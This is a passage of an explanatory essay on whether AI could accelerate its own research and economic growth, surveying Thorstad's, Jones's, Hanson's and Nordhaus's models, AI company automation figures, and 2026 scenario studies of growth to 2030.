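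Thorstad's main evidence against sustained acceleration is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries increased agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but crop yields per acre grew more slowly. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Even a better fisherman has only the harder fish left to catch, and he thinks the same will be true when AI systems do the research. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

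This argument shows that $b$ is above zero, which is already an assumption of Jones's equation. To rule out acceleration, Thorstad would also need to show that $b$ is larger than $m$. His example of computer chips suggests that $b$ is smaller. Chip research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times, so the returns ratio was about 5. Because the researchers were people, their number didn't double with each doubling of density. If it had, at no extra cost, progress would have accelerated despite the sharp fall in research productivity.

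A ratio of 5 shows that falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion. The fall compounds with each improvement, as Thorstad says, but the growth of an AI workforce compounds too. The ratio doesn't mean that AI could have made chips improve without limit, because chip research also needs factories and physical experiments.

Thorstad has a better case against prolonged acceleration. In the simple model, a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, and $m$ and $b$ would have to remain favourable throughout. The available estimates come from short periods in which people did nearly all the research. A method may also approach the best possible performance, after which $b$ would rise sharply. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would also provide a thousand times as many AI researchers without making any of them a thousand times as intelligent. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence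 is therefore more convincing against a vast increase in intelligence than against a few years of accelerating AI research.

### What AI companies report

AI companies now publish some figures on how much of their research AI does. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time staff spend on each, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervised it.

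This rapid rise has only a limited direct effect on the pace of research. If Claude did 26 percent of the work without taking up any staff time, the same people could do $1/0.74$, or about 1.35 times, as much work. For their productivity to rise fourfold, as Anthropic staff estimated, they would also have to do the remaining 74 percent about three times as fast. Claude also helps with that work, but supervising it takes time, so the 26 percent and fourfold figures are hard to reconcile unless the help is very large.

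Other company figures are hard to convert into research progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code may not mean better research. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests OpenAI found the work valuable, but it did not publish the starting share, so the final share could still be small.

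If research had already become several times faster, capabilities would probably be improving faster too, but Epoch's index has not accelerated again since its speed-up in 2024. AI could still be contributing substantially. In Jones's model, research effort has to keep growing just to maintain steady progress, so AI labour may be making up for ideas that are getting harder to find. One can't tell from a steady trend alone how much of the effort now comes from AI.

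Forecasts about the loop can concern either automation or acceleration. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective computing power, which combines more computing with better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the chance at 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. These forecasts could all be reasonable, because an AI system could do all the research needed to build its successor and still take longer to produce each new generation than the last.

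## Growth models in which machines replace labour

An AI system that could build its own successor would speed up AI research, but output also depends on nursing, construction, transport and all the other work that people do. Growth models of machine labour describe what would happen if machines could do that work too. The economy would probably grow faster, mainly because it can use its output to make more machines but not more workers. While machines still need workers, each machine added to a fixed number of workers adds less output than the last, and growth slows to the pace that technology and population allow.

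If machines could do all the work, that limit on growth would disappear, because an economy could again use its output to add workers. It would do so by building machines instead of through larger families, as in Kremer's model.

### Hanson's model of machine labour

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, turned this idea into a growth model in 1998. Output is

$$Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}$$

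where $A$ is general technology, $L$ is labour, $M$ is ordinary computers, and $K$ is all other capital, including education. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost too much for anyone to build. Ordinary computers make workers more productive during this period, so wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers until the return is no better than on other computers.

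The steady growth rate of output is

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + \alpha g_H + \gamma c}{1-\beta-\gamma}$$

where $g_H$ is the growth rate of the human population and $c$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. When machines can replace people, labour's weight $\alpha$ moves to computers. Hanson used weights of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumed that technology grows 1 percent a year, that population grows 1.5 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. Growth before and after the change is then

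$$\frac{1 + 0.25 \times 1.5 + 0.02 \times 34.7}{1-0.5-0.02} \approx 4.3\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + 0.27 \times 34.7}{1-0.5-0.27} \approx 45\%$$

World output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Most of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices stayed constant, machine labour would raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent. If they halved every 3.7 years, as the cost of computing on graphics processors did between 2015 and 2022, growth would reach about 26 percent. Hanson's result therefore depends on improvement in computers, which affects a quarter of the economy instead of a fiftieth once machines replace labour.

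People might keep some jobs because customers like being served by a human. If those jobs kept a fifth of labour's original weight, output would double every 27 months, and wages would keep rising with output. Without such jobs, wages would fall as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live. People who owned capital could still grow richer.

Hanson considered these figures conservative because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate. He also tried a version in which technology and computers improve with experience. In that version, moving just 4 percent of labour's weight to machines made steady growth impossible, so growth could only accelerate. But that version starts very close to the threshold, so the result reflects the model's sensitivity more than the likely effect of a little automation. Both versions assume that people can build machines instantly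 and that the machines never wear out.

### How the elasticity of substitution changes growth

Machines might replace people easily in some work and poorly in other work. Economists summarise this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Suppose machines $K$ and workers $L$ start out equally important:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

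The table keeps the number of workers at 1 and adds machines. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $\sqrt{KL}$.

| Machines | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never goes above 2 however many machines there are. The owners of the thousand machines earn only 0.1 percent of all income, because machines are plentiful and workers are scarce. With an elasticity of 2, they earn 97 percent, and each additional machine adds at least a quarter of a unit of output. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then keep growing by at least 5 percent a year, with no new workers and no new technology, as long as its machines didn't wear out.

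If the machines also improved every year, the growth rate would keep rising. William Nordhaus, who had measured the falling cost of computing, used this result to look in economic data for early signs of acceleration.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, assumed a constant number of workers, information capital that becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Growth in his simulation is unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages are growing 200 percent a year by year 80, even though workers receive a shrinking share of income. Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. Output in his simulation grows faster than exponentially but does not become infinite at a finite date.

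Growth could also accelerate if people spend a growing share of their income on the goods that are getting cheaper fastest. Those goods would come to dominate the economy, and overall growth would approach their rate of improvement. If people instead spend more of their income on things that improve slowly, such as handmade goods, the slow sectors would hold growth down. The second effect is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol.

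Nordhaus derived seven predictions and checked them against American data.

| Prediction | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods with the fastest-falling prices | It shifted slightly away from them, 1929–2012 | Failed |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed |
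| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.4% in 1960–1990 to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Failed |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passed |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 1.8% a year in 1960–1990 to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Failed |

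The economy passed two of the seven tests, but even on those Nordhaus estimated that the break in growth was about a century away. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

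*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, counts four of the six production-side predictions as rejected. The other objection to a pessimistic reading of the data is that statisticians miss many benefits of free or rapidly improving digital products. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy most information technology, so its benefits should appear in their output. Consumers' purchases of it were about 2.5 percent of GDP. He wrote that if statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, the national figure would be too low by 0.025 points, but the correct product is 0.25 points. An underestimate of that size is noticeable when productivity grows only 1.3 percent a year, but it could hide an acceleration only if it had been growing.

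The tests are good evidence that computers were not transforming growth by the early 2010s, but much weaker evidence about AI. Nordhaus treats the elasticity as a constant that can be estimated from past data. However, the computers in those data could not write programs or answer customers' questions. If AI makes machines better substitutes for workers, the elasticity changes, and earlier trends would not have predicted the change.

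Nordhaus (2021) is a revised version published in an economics journal, and according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* it still found no sign of a break before 2100. Some of the evidence has since changed. Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026) reports that American productivity growth has sped up over the past several years, perhaps partly because of AI, and that AI-related investment added about half a percentage point to American growth in 2025. The faster productivity growth would improve the result of the productivity test. The investment is less relevant, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not it later makes anyone more productive.

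### The case for explosive growth

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy states the argument in terms of increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input more than doubles output. Labour, capital and technology together have increasing returns, but capital and technology alone do not. Growth therefore accelerated only while higher output led to a larger population, and AI that could replace workers would again allow higher output to increase the effective supply of labour.

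Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons why replacing labour with machines could raise growth about tenfold. The first is that the economy would again have increasing returns. The second is that firms could add AI workers much faster than a human population grows. The third is that automating many tasks within a short period would greatly increase output, so growth would be very high for some years even if it later fell back. This last argument requires neither increasing returns nor a lasting acceleration, so evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't refute it.

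In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu added that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries that were catching up with richer ones. Those countries could copy existing technology, as in Lucas's model of catching up, but adding AI workers is partly copying too. These cases therefore give some support to the claim that an economy can build and organise quickly enough to grow 10 percent a year, but little to a claim of 30 percent.

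How much growth machine labour would bring depends on what else machines can do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey models in which AI helps to produce goods and models in which it also helps to produce knowledge. In the first kind, capital can in effect reproduce itself, while in the second it can also improve itself. The main cases are:

| What machines do | What happens to growth |
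|---|---|
| Some tasks, while people remain essential for others | Output reaches a higher level, then growth returns to about its old rate |
| All production, with fixed technology | Growth is constant, at a rate set by investment and output per machine |
| All production, with steadily improving machines | The growth rate keeps rising but stays finite |
| All production and all research | Growth can become hyperbolic |

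Automating all production would not by itself cause explosive growth. In the second case, the growth rate is the share of output invested, divided by the value of capital needed per unit of yearly output, minus wear. American capital is worth about 3.5 years of output and loses about 5 percent of its value a year. If the economy invested a quarter of its output and fully automated capital were no more productive than that, growth would be

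$$\frac{25\%}{3.5} - 5\% \approx 2\%$$

This growth rate is close to today's. If each dollar of machines produced three times as much, growth would be about 16 percent. The cost of machine workers therefore matters as much as their ability to do the work.

The last case allows much more. Suppose machines $K$ do everything, output is $AK$, and a share $s$ of it goes into new machines. Some of the machines do research, which follows Jones's equation:

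$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sAK, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \delta K^m A^{1-b}$$

In time, the growth rate of technology approaches $\frac{ms}{1+b}A$, so it rises in proportion to technology itself. Growth is then hyperbolic with an exponent of 2, as in Kremer's model. Any positive $m$ is enough for progress to accelerate, because a growing economy keeps adding researchers, so ideas getting harder to find can delay the singularity but can't prevent it. When AI researchers had to share a fixed amount of computing power, progress accelerated only if $m$ was greater than $b$.

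However, the equations leave out everything that could remain scarce, including land, energy, chip factories that take years to build, and tasks that still need a person. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, includes models with singularities of this kind and shows how a few slow tasks can prevent them.

### Weak links

Charles Jones develops this objection in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He thinks AI could well speed up growth, but expects "weak links", essential tasks that improve slowly, to limit the acceleration. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not nearly 100 million times as productive. Although the computer does its part almost instantly, the rest of the job still takes time.

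Suppose half of all tasks, measured by their share of costs, become free and unlimited. If the other tasks continue as before, output rises by a factor of

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

as long as the elasticity between tasks is below 1. If the people who did the automated tasks can all move to the remaining ones, those tasks get twice as many workers, and output doubles again.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if nobody moves | Output if freed workers move |
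|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Conversable Economist reports Jones's result that replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure for an elasticity of 0.2 if no workers move to other tasks. Making half of all work free would then raise GDP by about as much as nine years of growth at 2 percent.

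Weak links limit how far output can rise, but output can still grow fast before it reaches that limit. A fourfold increase in output adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth if it takes 20 years, and 2.3 points if it takes 60. Erdil and Besiroglu raise this possibility in their point about rapid automation.

Weak links can also keep growth steady while machines take over nearly everything. Suppose that each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks people still do, and that the elasticity is 0.5. Once people move to the remaining tasks, output per person grows by about 2 percent a year. After 300 years, people do only 5 percent of the original tasks, but growth is no faster than at the start. Capital doesn't get all the income either, because automated products become cheap and people spend a larger share of their money on what is still scarce. To grow 30 percent a year in this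 way, the economy would have to automate about 12 percent of the remaining tasks every year.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied this reasoning to past automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes their results that AI might raise output by 4 percent by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. The essay attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their different views of such bottlenecks.

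The evidence for weak links is good for the technologies studied so far but uncertain for AI, for two reasons. First, estimates of the elasticity between kinds of work range from below 1 to above 1, and the table shows how much that matters. Second, businesses can redesign their work to avoid an expensive task, so the elasticity may be higher over 20 years than over two. Airlines, for example, replaced much of the work of ticket clerks by letting passengers book for themselves, without building a machine to do the clerk's job.

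The larger uncertainty is whether people will stay essential to any important task. An economy in which people do 5 percent of the essential tasks would grow very differently from one in which they do none, because only the second can grow as fast as machines can multiply. If AI and robots did every task, the bottlenecks would be things such as energy, raw materials, experiments and legal permission. These could slow growth a great deal, but past data on how easily machines replace workers can't be used to estimate by how much.

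### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also co-wrote the most detailed scenarios published in 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute. The paper divides the American economy into tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. In the scenarios, AI can affect only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, which employs 62 percent of workers. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

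| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Results for 2030* | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
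| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, growth in the model is 2 percent, labour's share is 60 percent and unemployment is 3.8 percent. The gain in overall efficiency is roughly labour's share of income, times the share of tasks done with AI, times the logarithm of the productivity gain. For the substantial scenario this gives

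$$0.6 \times 0.12 \times 0.45 \approx 3\%$$

GDP rises by more than that because higher returns attract more investment.

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other jobs, where workers have become relatively scarce, are 34 percent higher.

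The 15 percent growth rate in 2030 comes from AI spreading quickly through the economy, and nothing in the model implies that it would last. Faster research contributes very little, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent. If AI eventually did all cognitive work for free, people would still do 38 percent of the original tasks. Output per worker would then rise by a factor of about $(1/0.376)^2$, or seven, provided the displaced workers all moved to other jobs and investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at today's return. At the 2030 pace, the economy would use up that gain in about a dozen years. Growth would then slow unless robots took over physical work or research sped up much more than it does in the model. Korinek and colleagues say they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so the true effect on innovation could be larger.

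The result also depends on how quickly investors can supply chips, data centres and other capital. The paper assumes that a 1 percent rise in the return on capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. If supply increased by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher.

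This is the company model behind Jack Clark's remark that American output could be almost 50 percent larger in 2030 than in 2024, a figure that includes ordinary growth. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* stresses that the extreme scenario is not a prediction, and Clark acknowledged that the number sounds far-fetched.

### From 4 percent a year to 30

In September 2026, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accepted that AI capabilities might explode but still expected growth of only 4 to 5 percent a year. They concluded that double-digit growth in advanced economies is "extremely unlikely" over the next 10 to 15 years, according to *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, OODA Loop's brief on their essay. They were responding to much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and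 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 percent or more.

AI capabilities could explode while economic growth stays moderate, if firms are slow to use them. In Korinek and colleagues' formula, if AI is as capable as in the extreme scenario but firms use it for only 20 percent of the work it could affect, instead of 60 percent, the efficiency gain by 2030 falls from about 14 percent to 5 percent. That is not far above the gain in the substantial scenario. Growth could also stay moderate if AI eventually doubled output but took 25 to 35 years to do so. Output would double if half of all tasks became free, the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, and no workers moved to other tasks. Over that period, the doubling would add 2 to 3 percentage points a year, bringing total growth to about 4 to 5 percent. Electricity took a long time to raise productivity, which is a reason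 to take such slow adoption seriously.

Models with faster growth usually assume that automation goes much further. Tom Cunningham's collection, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), includes a 2024 study by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do all work within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year, and wages fall by about 85 percent. If full automation takes only five years, output doubles every four years, about the same growth rate. In that model, the speed of automation mainly affects when fast growth begins, and growth stays fast because no essential task requires a human.

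Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth accelerates well before full automation, earlier than the modellers expected. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year with 30 percent of tasks automated, but growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In the extreme Anthropic scenario, AI also does 30 percent of tasks, nearly all of them without a worker, and growth is 15 percent. The two models are therefore closer on the effect of a given amount of automation than they appear from their headline results. Jones does disagree with both, estimating that replacing half of all inputs would raise output by 19 percent, because he assumes that tasks are much harder to substitute for one another.

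People's forecasts of growth also depend on how researchers ask for them. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, and put the answers into the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about 10 percent of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario. Ezra Karger and colleagues instead asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast growth directly. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, even if AI progressed rapidly, only the AI specialists expected growth of more than 4 percent a year. The surveys don't show whether people underestimate what their views of AI imply or expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

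Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities improve, how fast firms adopt them and how much productivity rises. Economic growth will be slow to distinguish the three scenarios, since almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. The share of all tasks done with AI should be more informative. Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that it was about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. To reach the modest scenario by the start of 2030, it would have to double about every 28 months, compared with every 13 or 14 months for the substantial scenario and every nine or ten for the extreme one.
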